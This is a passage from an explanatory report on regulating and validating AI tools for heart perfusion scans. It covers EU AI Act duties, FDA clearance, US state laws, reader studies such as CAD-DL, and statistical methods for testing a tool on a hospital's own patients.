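| Stop the tool | Switch it off | Switch it off, though the patient has already had the lower dose |

The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a denoiser's maker has some room to argue about how much applies. But it would be hard to argue that a physician can disregard an altered image when the laboratory has no readable original. A maker that wants to comply should at least let the reader open the original with one click, and should tell hospitals the lowest dose at which the original is still usable.

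### What the hospital must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the tool and suspend it if there is reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data suit the tool's intended purpose. In a heart laboratory, that plausibly includes the tracer dose. A hospital that cuts the dose below the range specified by the denoiser's maker could then breach Article 26 before any patient is harmed.

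Article 26 lets the hospital choose the overseer. For a classifier, the interpreting physician is the natural choice, because she can compare its score with the slices. For a denoiser, a physicist is probably better placed, because he or she can scan a test object with defects of known size and check which ones are still visible after denoising. A hospital could easily make the mistake of naming the physician as overseer of every tool because she signs the report.

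The hospital must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose and is at least six months. That minimum is short for a heart patient. The woman with the missed narrowing had her heart attack four months after the scan. If she had then taken three months to find a lawyer, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted hers.

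Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not require hospitals to explain the AI's role in a decision to affected people who ask. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), says they must and cites Article 26. The article requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an AI system, but only for the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and border control. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the article gives a patient having a perfusion scan no right to learn that a classifier scored it, though national law may.

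### When the European duties start

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council moved it to 2 August 2028. (Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026, which was not the date for medical devices even before the change.)

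Many products will not have to comply in 2028 either. A tool that was on the EU market before the deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the date that matters is when the company sold the first copy of that model. If a company sells a classifier to one clinic in June 2028, a private hospital that buys the same model in 2031 will have no duties under Article 26, and the company will have none under Article 14, as long as the design has not changed significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay major improvements afterwards.

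Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article does not define "public authorities", so it is unclear how many publicly owned hospitals the exception covers. In countries where most hospitals are public, whether the older tools ever come under the oversight rules will depend on how the term is interpreted.

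The oversight duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt rules that limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. Those rules may limit the company's oversight duties under Article 14, but not the hospital's under Article 26.

A separate proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, goes much further. It would revise device law to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament (2025), and would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Device makers wanted a single set of rules. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) opposed the move, arguing that the Act already has ways to avoid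 duplication and that EU law should be stable.

Parliamentary committees had tried to make the same change through the July amendment. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign group's briefing, warned that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful duties. The final text moved only machinery to Section B. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December on the revision of device law. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree. A hospital therefore can't yet be sure that Article 26 will ever apply to its heart scans.

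A related duty, already in force under Article 4 of the AI Act, requires companies and hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment softened this duty, and hospitals now don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### What US clearance covers

In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market through FDA clearance. The company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and the FDA clears it for a stated intended use, which specifies the purpose, patients and users for which the company may market it. The FDA usually clears image-reading software as an aid to a physician. For example, its regulation on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and certain other images describes the software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified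 radiologist".

This wording binds the company much more than the physician. A company that advertised such a product as a substitute for the radiologist would be selling it for a use the FDA had not cleared. But US law generally bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device for a patient, even outside its intended use. If a physician signs whatever the software suggests, the FDA has no routine way to find out, and her conduct is mainly a matter for her hospital, the state medical board and the courts. Clearance also doesn't require the hospital to give her training, time or access to the original images, though Article 26 arguably would.

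Some software that advises physicians needs no FDA clearance. Congress exempted it in 2016 on several conditions. One is that the physician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software is not intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and became more lenient toward tools that give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA could not extend the exemption to image analysis, because the statute excludes it.

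Denoisers, attenuation correction, TPD programs and classifiers that read polar maps therefore remain devices, even if they clearly explain their output. An LLM that turns the physician's own segment scores into sentences might qualify for the exemption, since it doesn't process the image. It would not qualify if it also analyzed the slices and proposed a diagnosis. A laboratory that adds an image-reading feature to its drafting tool could turn unregulated software into a device with little visible change on the screen.

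### State laws on reviewing AI output

States can regulate the physician directly, as Texas does through Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. The law lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if they act within the scope of their license and no other law forbids the use. Practitioners must review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients about the use of AI, a right that the EU's AI Act does not give patients.

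The Texas duty very likely covers an AI-drafted report. It is less clear whether a denoised image counts as a "record", or whether a probability does before someone saves it in the patient's file. The law also requires the physician to review the record, which isn't quite the same as checking it against the scan, since a physician could read the whole draft and sign it without opening the images.

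California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless it was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider", so review is optional. The law would apply to an AI-written letter telling a patient that his scan was normal, but not to the report the laboratory sends to his cardiologist.

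### What the professional bodies propose

Professional bodies have generally been no more specific than legislators about who should check what, though they could be, since they know how a scan is read.

In nuclear cardiology, the IAEA group comes closest to specifying what the physician should do before signing a report. Its white paper advises checking the AI output against the raw data but does not require it.

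The AI task force of the US-based Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging puts more emphasis on companies' responsibility. *Ethical Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Herington, McCradden and colleagues, 2023) names accountability as one of four ethical risks of AI devices, and treats it as a problem for developers as well as physicians. The other three concern the autonomy of patients and clinicians, openness about how well a device performs, and fairness to marginalized groups. The task force's recommendations are preliminary, and no regulator enforces them.

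In 2021, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine and the European Association of Cardiovascular Imaging published a joint position paper on AI by Slart, Williams and colleagues. It mainly explains machine-learning methods and how to bring them into the clinic, so it is more useful for understanding a tool as a physician than for assigning duties as a hospital. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology is further from setting a rule, since its experts still consider clinician oversight an unresolved problem.

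The American College of Radiology focuses on the institution. Since 2024 it has run ARCH-AI, a program which recognizes imaging departments that have an AI governance group, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. These criteria are quite similar to the requirements of Article 26, but participation is voluntary. In 2020 the college and the Radiological Society of North America also told the FDA that it was too early for AI to read images without a physician.

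The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts AI by how much of the work the machine does. Its classes are part of the code set that American physicians use for billing:

- **Assistive** software detects clinically relevant data without analyzing it or drawing conclusions. An example would be a program that marks dim regions on the slices.
- **Augmentative** software analyzes or measures data to give a clinically meaningful result, as TPD programs do.
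- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches conclusions without a physician taking part at the time.

The AMA says a physician still has to interpret the data and write a report if the software is assistive or augmentative. It divides autonomous software into three levels. At the first, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must act to put it into effect. At the second, the software starts the process but gives the physician a chance to override it. At the third, it starts treatment or other management, and the physician has to step in to stop it.

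These levels are useful for decisions about the rest scan. A tool that recommends skipping the scan and waits for approval leaves the decision with the physician. The same software, with the same accuracy, could instead cancel the second injection unless somebody objects, in which case a physician busy with another patient has in effect agreed. Denoisers fit the levels poorly because they don't detect or measure anything, yet they can change what every later program and reader finds. The scheme was written to describe services on a bill, so "assistive" does not mean "low risk".

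The proposals and laws differ most in whom they address and whether anyone can enforce them:

| Source | Who must act | At which step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Company | Design, before sale | From August 2028, with exemptions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Throughout use | From August 2028, with exemptions |
| FDA clearance | Company | Before sale, and in marketing | Yes |
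| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner | Review of AI-created records | Yes, in Texas |
| California AB 3030 | Facility, clinic or practice | Before a message goes to the patient | Yes, but review is optional |
| IAEA group | Physician | Before signing | No |
| Nuclear medicine society's task force | Developers and physicians | Deployment | No |
| College of Radiology's ARCH-AI | Imaging department | Selection, testing and use | No, voluntary |
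| AMA classes | Physician, unless the AI is autonomous | Interpretation and report | For billing only |

### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Nearly all these texts assume that a qualified person who looks at the AI's output will catch its mistakes. A critic in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

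A hypothetical example shows when physician oversight catches a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of every 100 patients with obstructive CAD, and a physician reading alone also misses 10. If their mistakes were unrelated and either could flag the disease, both would miss only 1 patient in 100 (0.10 × 0.10). If the physician always accepts the classifier's answer, they miss the same 10 patients as the classifier, and the hospital pays for a review that catches none of its errors. Real laboratories must fall between these extremes. Some scans are hard for everyone, for instance when all three main arteries are badly narrowed, so even a fully independent reader would not reduce the figure to 1. Tambone and colleagues call for research on this convergence of human and AI errors. Experiments on automation bias suggest that physicians sometimes accept bad advice.

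A physician can add something to an AI-assisted report only if she has her own evidence, the knowledge to judge it, the authority to disagree and enough time. The rules cover some of these conditions better than others.

The oversight requirements are strongest on authority. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, and Article 26 requires the hospital to give overseers authority as well as training. A hospital that disciplined a physician for every override would have trouble showing that it had given the physician that authority.

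The knowledge needed for oversight is harder to secure. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. They argue that hospitals need to start training staff now, because nobody can oversee a tool without understanding its limits. This advice is sound even if the timetable changes, but the weakened Article 4 gives hospitals little legal reason to follow it.

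Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this requirement is difficult to enforce. They also argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning on the login screen might satisfy an inspector, but it won't help much if the classifier's score appears in large red type before the physician has seen the slices.

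Neither article mentions the time this checking takes. If a physician reads 30 scans a day and needs two minutes to properly compare each AI result with the original images, checking adds an hour of work. If the hospital bought the AI so that she could read 40 scans a day, checking takes 80 minutes, and she also has 10 more scans to read. Even if she is well trained and free to override any result, she might still approve the last dozen scans with only a glance.

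For remote biometric identification, which picks out people by features such as the face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for medicine, where it leaves the form of oversight unspecified. There are decent reasons not to require a second physician for every scan. It would be expensive, many hospitals could not find one, and a delayed result can also harm a patient. But the Act could have included a more modest requirement, such as that the physician be able to see the unaltered image.

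The EU AI Act treats human oversight as one safeguard among several. Article 14 describes it as particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and the quality of the training data. That order is right, particularly for a denoiser, whose safety has to depend mainly on testing before use.

Hospitals could also read "support" in Article 26 as including enough time to do the checking. This seems the natural reading, since an overseer without enough time is hardly supported, but the article isn't explicit. The July amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could settle the question.

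## Choosing a tool and testing it on local patients

A hospital should test classifiers as well as denoisers before use, even though the physician can check a classifier's results against the slices. If she knows that the classifier misses a quarter of the diseased women scanned on the laboratory's older camera, she can read women's scans from that camera with more suspicion. If nobody has measured the miss rate, neither she nor the hospital can later explain why they trusted the tool.

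It makes sense to start with the quick checks. Comparing a product's intended use with the laboratory's patients takes an afternoon, whereas testing it on past scans can take months.

### Matching the tool to the laboratory

The hospital should compare the intended use in the tool's FDA clearance with its laboratory's practice, including the tracer, the cameras, the kind of stress (exercise or drugs) and the share of patients who go home without a rest scan. Tracers are easy to overlook, and Papadimitroulas, Angelidis and colleagues note that most deep learning studies of SPECT use scans made with a single tracer and don't explicitly account for differences between tracers.

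A product's intended use can be much broader than the evidence behind it. The FDA might clear a product for all adults who have SPECT scans, even though only 20 people in the maker's tests had no rest scan. A laboratory that skips the rest scan for half its patients should ask the vendor how many such patients were tested. It should also ask whether any of its own scans were in the training data, since developers use large registries that many hospitals contribute to. Testing a model on patients whose scans were used to train it will make it look better than it is.

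The hospital also needs to know what the tool predicts. Some models learn to predict what angiography will show, and others learn to agree with expert readers, which is an easier task. Sciagrà and colleagues compare two studies that applied almost the same algorithms to 566 and 1,007 polar maps. The best accuracy was 76.5 percent in the first study, which used angiography as the reference standard, and 93 percent in the second, which used the consensus of two experienced readers. A hospital that compared only the accuracy figures would probably buy the second model. But a model trained to agree with experts will tend to repeat their mistakes, such as calling a scan normal when all three main arteries are badly narrowed.

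Developers often use expert readings because angiograms are scarce. In *Artificial intelligence-powered coronary artery disease diagnosis from SPECT myocardial perfusion imaging*, only 281 of the 940 patients had an angiogram.

### Reading the published evidence

The most important performance figures come from hospitals that played no part in the model's development. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that read exercise electrocardiograms from one center. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 93.6 percent in the developers' first test but 64.6 percent in a separate group of 91 patients. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, stayed at about 93 percent. In the second group, the model missed more disease without producing more false alarms, a failure that busy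 physicians would be unlikely to notice.

Small samples are still common. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *D-SPECT combined with deep learning predicts obstructive coronary artery disease*, studied 92 patients in all. Teodoru, Tonch-Cerbu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, list insufficient external validation among the main obstacles to routine use. Sciagrà and colleagues recommend the PRIME checklist, which sets out the steps of a sound machine-learning study in heart imaging. A hospital can use it to check a vendor's papers.

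Even a good result in external testing shows only how the software performs on its own. To learn whether it helps physicians, a hospital needs a reader study, in which physicians interpret the same scans with and without the software.

### The CAD-DL reader study

In 2022, Miller, Kuronuma and colleagues published the best-known reader study in nuclear cardiology, *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Physician Interpretation of Myocardial Perfusion Imaging*. It tested CAD-DL, a model by Otaki and coworkers that marks the region its result is based on.

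CAD-DL uses polar maps of perfusion, wall motion and wall thickening, along with the patient's age, sex, and left ventricular volume when full and when contracted. The developers trained it on 3,578 patients, 63 percent of whom had obstructive CAD. It produces two maps to explain its result. The attention map highlights the regions that contributed most to the prediction, based on how strongly the result depends on the network's response to each region. The probability map assigns each of the 17 segments to one of five categories. The software derives the probability map from the attention map, so a physician can't treat agreement between them as confirmation.

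The researchers chose 240 patients from two sites that had supplied no training data. All had undergone angiography within 180 days of the scan, and half had obstructive CAD. Three physicians first read each scan in the usual way, with the medical history, the raw views, the moving pictures and the standard software measurements. They then read it again with CAD-DL's results. The researchers showed the physicians how to open the results but, to imitate ordinary practice, gave them no threshold or rule for changing their minds.

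The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score was the summed stress score (SSS).

| Who or what scored the scans | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
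| Reader 1 (4 years' experience) | 0.756 | 0.805 |
| Reader 2 (2 years) | 0.730 | 0.750 |
| Reader 3 (over 20 years) | 0.733 | 0.751 |
| Average of the three readers' scores | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| TPD | 0.718 | – |
| CAD-DL alone | – | 0.793 |

The gain in the averaged score, from 0.747 to 0.779, means the physicians ranked about three more pairs in every 100 correctly (p = 0.003). But averaging three people's scores removes some of their individual errors, and a patient normally gets one reader. A separate analysis that treated the readers individually gave 0.740 without AI and 0.769 with it. Only Reader 1's improvement was statistically significant.

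The physicians also rated each scan on a five-point scale from normal to definitely abnormal, and the researchers counted how often the AI moved a rating in the right direction:

| Patients | Readings | Moved the right way | Moved the wrong way | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructive CAD | 360 | 47 | 25 | 22 (6.1%) |
| No obstructive CAD | 360 | 80 | 40 | 40 (11.1%) |

Adding the two percentages gives the study's "net reclassification improvement" of 17.2 percent. The net gain was 62 readings out of 720, or 8.6 percent, so the 17.2 percent figure does not mean that 17 percent of patients got a better diagnosis. Most of the changes were small, such as from "definitely" to "probably" abnormal. Physicians moved only 26 readings from the normal side of the scale to the abnormal side or back. By the published counts, 18 of those changes were right and 8 were wrong.

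The 8 wrong changes matter for accountability because in each one a physician had the right answer and switched to a wrong one after seeing the AI result. Some of these changes may have been ordinary second thoughts. The physicians always had the AI result on their second look, and no comparison group read the scans twice without it, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking again. It also didn't test how well the physicians resisted deliberately wrong AI advice.

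Test results also depend on how many of the chosen patients are diseased. In a hypothetical example, a reader detects 80 percent of diseased patients and clears 70 percent of healthy ones. If half of 100 patients are diseased, the reader calls 55 scans abnormal, 40 of them correctly. If only 10 are diseased, the reader calls 35 abnormal, 8 of them correctly. A tool that looks helpful when half the sample is diseased can therefore produce mostly false alarms in an ordinary laboratory, where fewer patients are.

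The healthy patients in the study weren't typical either. A doctor had sent each of them for angiography, presumably often because the scan looked suspicious, and a quarter of them had a TPD of about 7 percent or more. This may have made the physicians and TPD look worse than they would in routine practice, and the AI look better by comparison.

Three of the researchers also received royalties from the heart-scan software that the team had built CAD-DL into. A hospital would want other researchers to repeat the results, although the royalties don't make them wrong.

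### When assisted physicians only match the AI

Physicians using CAD-DL scored 0.779, and CAD-DL alone scored 0.793. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.536), so the study doesn't show that the AI alone was better. There was also no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's accuracy, although they should have been able to, because they had the medical history and the raw views, which CAD-DL lacked.

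The CAD-DL study doesn't show that the physician's check is a formality or that a hospital could let the software read alone, partly because the AUC only measures how well a score ranks patients. A physician who notices that a patient moved during the scan and orders a repeat may prevent a serious error without visibly changing the AUC. The signed report also covers things that CAD-DL doesn't predict, such as whether a defect is a scar. Still, a hospital that tells patients "a doctor checks every result" implies that the checking catches mistakes, and the CAD-DL study is poor support for that claim.

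Reader studies elsewhere in radiology show how much the human contribution can vary:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Stroke on MRI** | | |
| Readers alone | 74.6% | 88.8% |
| AI alone | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| Readers with AI | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| **Blocked bowel in children, on X-ray** | | |
| Readers alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Readers with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |

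In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, the readers kept most of the AI's extra detections and rejected most of its false alarms, as oversight is supposed to ensure. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* covered X-ray screening for a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. With the AI, radiologists ruled the condition out more reliably but still missed about half the affected children. The AI had detected most of the children they missed, so the radiologists showed under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice.

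To tell which of these patterns it will get, a hospital needs more than one overall accuracy figure. It should count separately how many of the AI's mistakes its physicians correct and how many of the AI's correct results they overturn. If the two numbers are about equal, the physicians' review isn't making the readings more accurate, and the hospital needs to change how its physicians use the tool or stop using it.

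### What has come since 2022

Most newer studies of heart scans test improved software, not whether it helps physicians read the scans. One approach puts the AI result into a form that physicians already use. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Perfusion Scoring Improves the Diagnostic Accuracy of Myocardial Perfusion Imaging* (Miller, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2025) used a model's prediction for each artery to adjust the score of each point on the polar map, then calculated TPD and SSS from the adjusted map. In 555 test patients, the enhanced TPD had an AUC of 0.837, against 0.795 for the AI prediction alone and 0.737 for ordinary TPD. With a TPD of 5 percent as the cutoff, sensitivity rose from 72 to 79 percent and specificity from 62 to 70 percent. The enhanced TPD therefore detected about 23 more of the 329 diseased patients and cleared about 18 more of the 226 healthy patients.

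Singhal and colleagues see the familiar format as an advantage, and it will probably help physicians adopt the method, but it also makes the AI harder to notice. A physician can trace an ordinary TPD of 9 percent to particular dim regions. An enhanced TPD of 9 percent is partly a prediction about the arteries, so the slices could look almost normal. A laboratory that uses enhanced scores should label them as enhanced and show the ordinary ones next to them. Otherwise the physician may treat the TPD as an independent check on the AI when the AI has already altered it.

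For PET, Choi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.83 for an AI model and 0.80 for clinicians. They compared the model against clinicians rather than testing the two together, so it remains open whether clinicians who used the model would reach 0.83, exceed it or stay at 0.80.

*General purpose deep learning attenuation correction improves diagnostic accuracy of SPECT MPI*, by Shanbhag, Miller and colleagues, reports a much larger external test of attenuation correction without a CT. It included 746 patients from 72 sites in the United States, Canada and Finland, 27.6 percent of whom had obstructive CAD. TPD from the corrected images had an AUC of 0.768, against 0.727 without correction, and significantly outperformed two of three expert readers. Two readers called one 61-year-old woman's scan definitely normal, while the third called it definitely abnormal. Correction lowered her TPD from 8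 to 3 percent, and angiography found no obstructive disease.

In a second group of 320 patients, who also had CT correction, the two methods agreed well on average but less well for individuals. The differences in SSS were expected to fall between about −5.6 and 3.4 points for 95 percent of patients. A 5-point difference is enough to move a patient from "normal" to "mild", or from "mild" to "moderate".

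In *SPASHT*, Siegel and Jha (2025) trained a network to improve SPECT images made from a half, a third or a sixth of the usual number of views. They inserted artificial defects into real patients' scans, so they knew which scans had a defect and where. Human observers detected the defects better in the enhanced images than in the unenhanced ones. A hospital that wants to shorten its scans needs to compare the enhanced images with images made from the full set of views it now uses.

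None of this evidence comes from a trial comparing patients whose physicians used the AI with patients whose physicians didn't. Choi and colleagues, who searched the literature up to the end of June 2026, found that few studies of AI for detecting poor blood supply to the heart had measured its effect on how clinicians work, and even fewer had measured its effect on patients' health or on costs. Much of the SPECT evidence comes from one research group at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and its partners. Local testing would be worthwhile even with better published evidence, but for now it also has to supply some of the evidence that is missing.

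### Running the tool silently on past scans

In a silent run, the tool processes the laboratory's own past scans and nobody uses the results for patient care. The hospital should use consecutive scans, since staff who pick good examples will leave out the scans that cause trouble. It should fix the software version and the cutoff for an abnormal result in advance, and count the scans that the tool rejects or can't process. If the tool works on only 90 percent of patients, the laboratory has to run a second system for the rest.

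Suppose 100 of the past patients had obstructive CAD on angiography and the tool flagged 85 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 85 percent, but another 100 patients would give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of diseased patients and z is 1.96. With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 77 to 91 percent. If the laboratory finds only 30 diseased patients and the tool flags 25, the measured sensitivity is 83 percent, but the interval widens to about 66 to 93 percent. The tool might therefore be missing anywhere from one in 14 to one in three diseased patients.

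If 13 percent of patients go on to angiography and half of those have obstructive CAD, the laboratory needs about 1,540 scans to find 100 such patients. Small hospitals will have to pool their cases with others. The international reference set that the IAEA group proposes could also help them, although it can't reproduce a particular hospital's cameras and patients.

The tool's sensitivity means little without a comparison. The hospital already has two, the original signed reports and the ordinary TPD. Suppose the tool and the reports disagree about 14 of the 100 diseased patients, and the tool was right about 9 and the physician about 5. That is weak evidence that the tool is better, because 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 42 percent of the time. The cases are more informative than the count. If the 5 that the physician got right include three patients with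 tracer in the gut next to the heart, the laboratory has learned not to trust the tool on such patients.

The hospital should also check whether the tool's percentages are accurate for its own patients. A model trained on a group with a lot of disease tends to overestimate disease where it is less common. Suppose a score of 50 percent was accurate among patients like those in CAD-DL's training data, 63 percent of whom had obstructive CAD. In a laboratory where 10 percent of patients have it, correcting the score means multiplying the odds by (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.63/0.37), or about 0.065. The corrected probability is about 6 percent, provided that diseased hearts look the same in both places and healthy hearts do too. A physician who relies on the uncorrected scores will send far too many people for angiography.

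Denoisers need a different test, and the hospital has to do it before cutting the dose, while it still has new full-dose scans. If the camera stores each count separately, a physicist can take full-dose scans, discard half the counts at random and run the denoiser on the rest. Comparing the result with the original shows whether small defects have disappeared. The physicist can also insert artificial defects, as Siegel and Jha did. This doesn't require an angiogram, because the physicist already knows where each defect is.

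During a silent run, the tool may flag an old scan that the laboratory reported as normal. If a second physician agrees that there is a defect, somebody has to tell the patient or the referring doctor, and the hospital should choose that person before the run starts.

### Patients who never had an angiogram

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance. Verification bias is a worse problem in a silent run. It arises because the laboratory knows the true answer only for patients who had angiography, and doctors mostly order angiography when the scan looks abnormal. In *The Concordance between Myocardial Perfusion Imaging and Coronary Angiography*, a study from one Saudi heart center, 179 of the patients with angiograms had abnormal scans and only 49 had normal ones.

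Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example from cancer screening, with biopsy as the reference test. The arithmetic is the same for heart scans and angiography:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had the reference test | 75 | 40 |
| Disease found | 50 | 5 |
| Disease expected in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

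A hospital that counts only the patients with a reference test finds 55 with disease, 50 of whom had abnormal scans, and reports a sensitivity of 91 percent. But 5 of the 40 tested patients with normal scans had disease, and at that rate 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans would have it. After correction for the untested patients, sensitivity falls to 57 percent (67 of 117 diseased patients) and specificity rises from 58 to 91 percent. The scan therefore often misses disease and rarely gives false alarms, the opposite of what the hospital would conclude from the uncorrected figures.

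The effect also appears in research on perfusion scans. *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease*, a meta-analysis, puts the sensitivity of SPECT at 83 percent after excluding studies with verification bias. An earlier review that included such studies found 88 percent.

The correction is simple but fragile because it scales up results from a handful of patients. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent. The correction is more stable when there are more missed cases. They also re-examined a SPECT study of 14,273 patients, 13 percent of whom had angiography, in which 32 patients with disease had normal scans. Changing the 32 to 25 or 40 moved the corrected sensitivity of 65 percent by only three points. Few single hospitals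 will have that many missed cases.

The correction also assumes that referral for the reference test depended only on the scan result, which is rarely true in a heart laboratory. Patients who get an angiogram despite a normal scan often have severe symptoms, so they probably have more disease than others with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity would then be too low.

When the hospital compares an AI tool with its physicians, verification bias favors the physicians because their original reports largely determined which patients had angiography. Angiography therefore confirmed the disease they correctly reported, but most of the disease they missed went unconfirmed, including any that the tool would have caught. As a result, the silent run will overstate the physicians' sensitivity and often understate what the tool could add.

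The hospital can't eliminate this problem, but it can reduce it by following up every patient whom the tool flagged and the physician cleared, plus a random sample of those whom both called normal, and checking their records for later heart attacks or angiograms. This creates a milder problem, because *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a weaker reference test for patients with normal results overstates both sensitivity and specificity. For example, a patient with a narrowed artery who stays well for a year will count as healthy. The hospital should therefore report the angiography and follow-up results separately.

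### Checking subgroups

A tool can work badly for one group even when its overall accuracy is good. In the CAD-DL study, the readers' AUC rose with AI from 0.772 to 0.792 for men and from 0.658 to 0.714 for women. The readers were still less accurate on women's scans with AI than on men's scans without it. Only 29 of the women had obstructive CAD, about as many as in the example of 25 out of 30, so even this well-known study provides little information about how many diseased women the readers would miss.

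A tool's accuracy can depend as much on the type of stress test as on the patient's sex. Shanbhag and colleagues' corrected TPD had an AUC of 0.851 after exercise stress and 0.733 after drug-induced stress, and it was significantly better than uncorrected TPD only after exercise. A laboratory whose patients are mostly too frail for the treadmill can expect the tool to perform less well than its headline result suggests.

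Hospitals often can't get accuracy figures broken down by patient group or scanner from vendors. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* tabulates what makers of products approved in Japan disclosed about their reader studies. Several gave accuracy with and without AI, sometimes separately for specialists and trainees, but did not break it down by the patients' sex or age or by the make of scanner.

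Local subgroups are small, and a hospital that checks many of them may find false problems. If it tests ten unrelated subgroups at the usual 5 percent level, and the tool works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one apparent failure is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The hospital should choose a few groups beforehand where there is a physical reason to worry, such as women, very heavy patients and patients scanned on the older camera. If the tool does poorly in one of these groups, the hospital should test more cases and examine the individual errors. The poor result could also come from verification bias, for example if doctors send women with abnormal scans for angiography less often than men with abnormal scans.

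### When to refuse a tool

The hospital should write down what would make it reject the tool before it sees the results, because after months of work and a signed contract, a weak result can look good enough. It might require the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to be at least 75 percent. The tool that flagged 85 of 100 patients would pass. The one that flagged 25 of 30 would not, even though its measured sensitivity is nearly the same, and the hospital would have to find more cases before deciding. The hospital also needs a minimum for specificity, since a tool that flags every scan has perfect sensitivity.

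Some reasons to reject a tool don't require statistics. A hospital should turn down a denoiser that doesn't keep the original image, and any tool whose vendor won't say which patients it was tested on or won't allow a local test. It also has little reason to buy a classifier that does no better than the TPD software it already owns. This can easily happen. Sciagrà and colleagues describe a model that was only slightly better than TPD after its developers corrected for an unrepresentative training group.

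The hospital can also refuse a tool for only some scans. It might use an attenuation-correction tool only after exercise stress, or keep a classifier off the older camera until it has more cases from that camera. The hospital should build these limits into the software settings if possible, because a physician reading her thirtieth scan of the day may forget a limit she read in a memo.

Hospitals with the fewest specialists have the most to gain from a good tool, but they are also the least able to meet strict conditions such as assembling 100 diseased patients with angiograms. They could reasonably accept a test by a similar hospital with the same camera and protocol, and run a smaller local test mainly to check for gross failures. Thirty diseased patients would be enough to expose a tool that misses disease in half of them, though too few to show that a tool is good.

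One named person, preferably a physician who reads the scans, should sign the decision and record the software version, the test results and any limits on use. A new version may behave differently, so the approval should cover only the version the hospital tested. The physicians who read the scans should also get the test results, including the list of cases the tool got wrong.

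## How wrong AI advice misleads image readers

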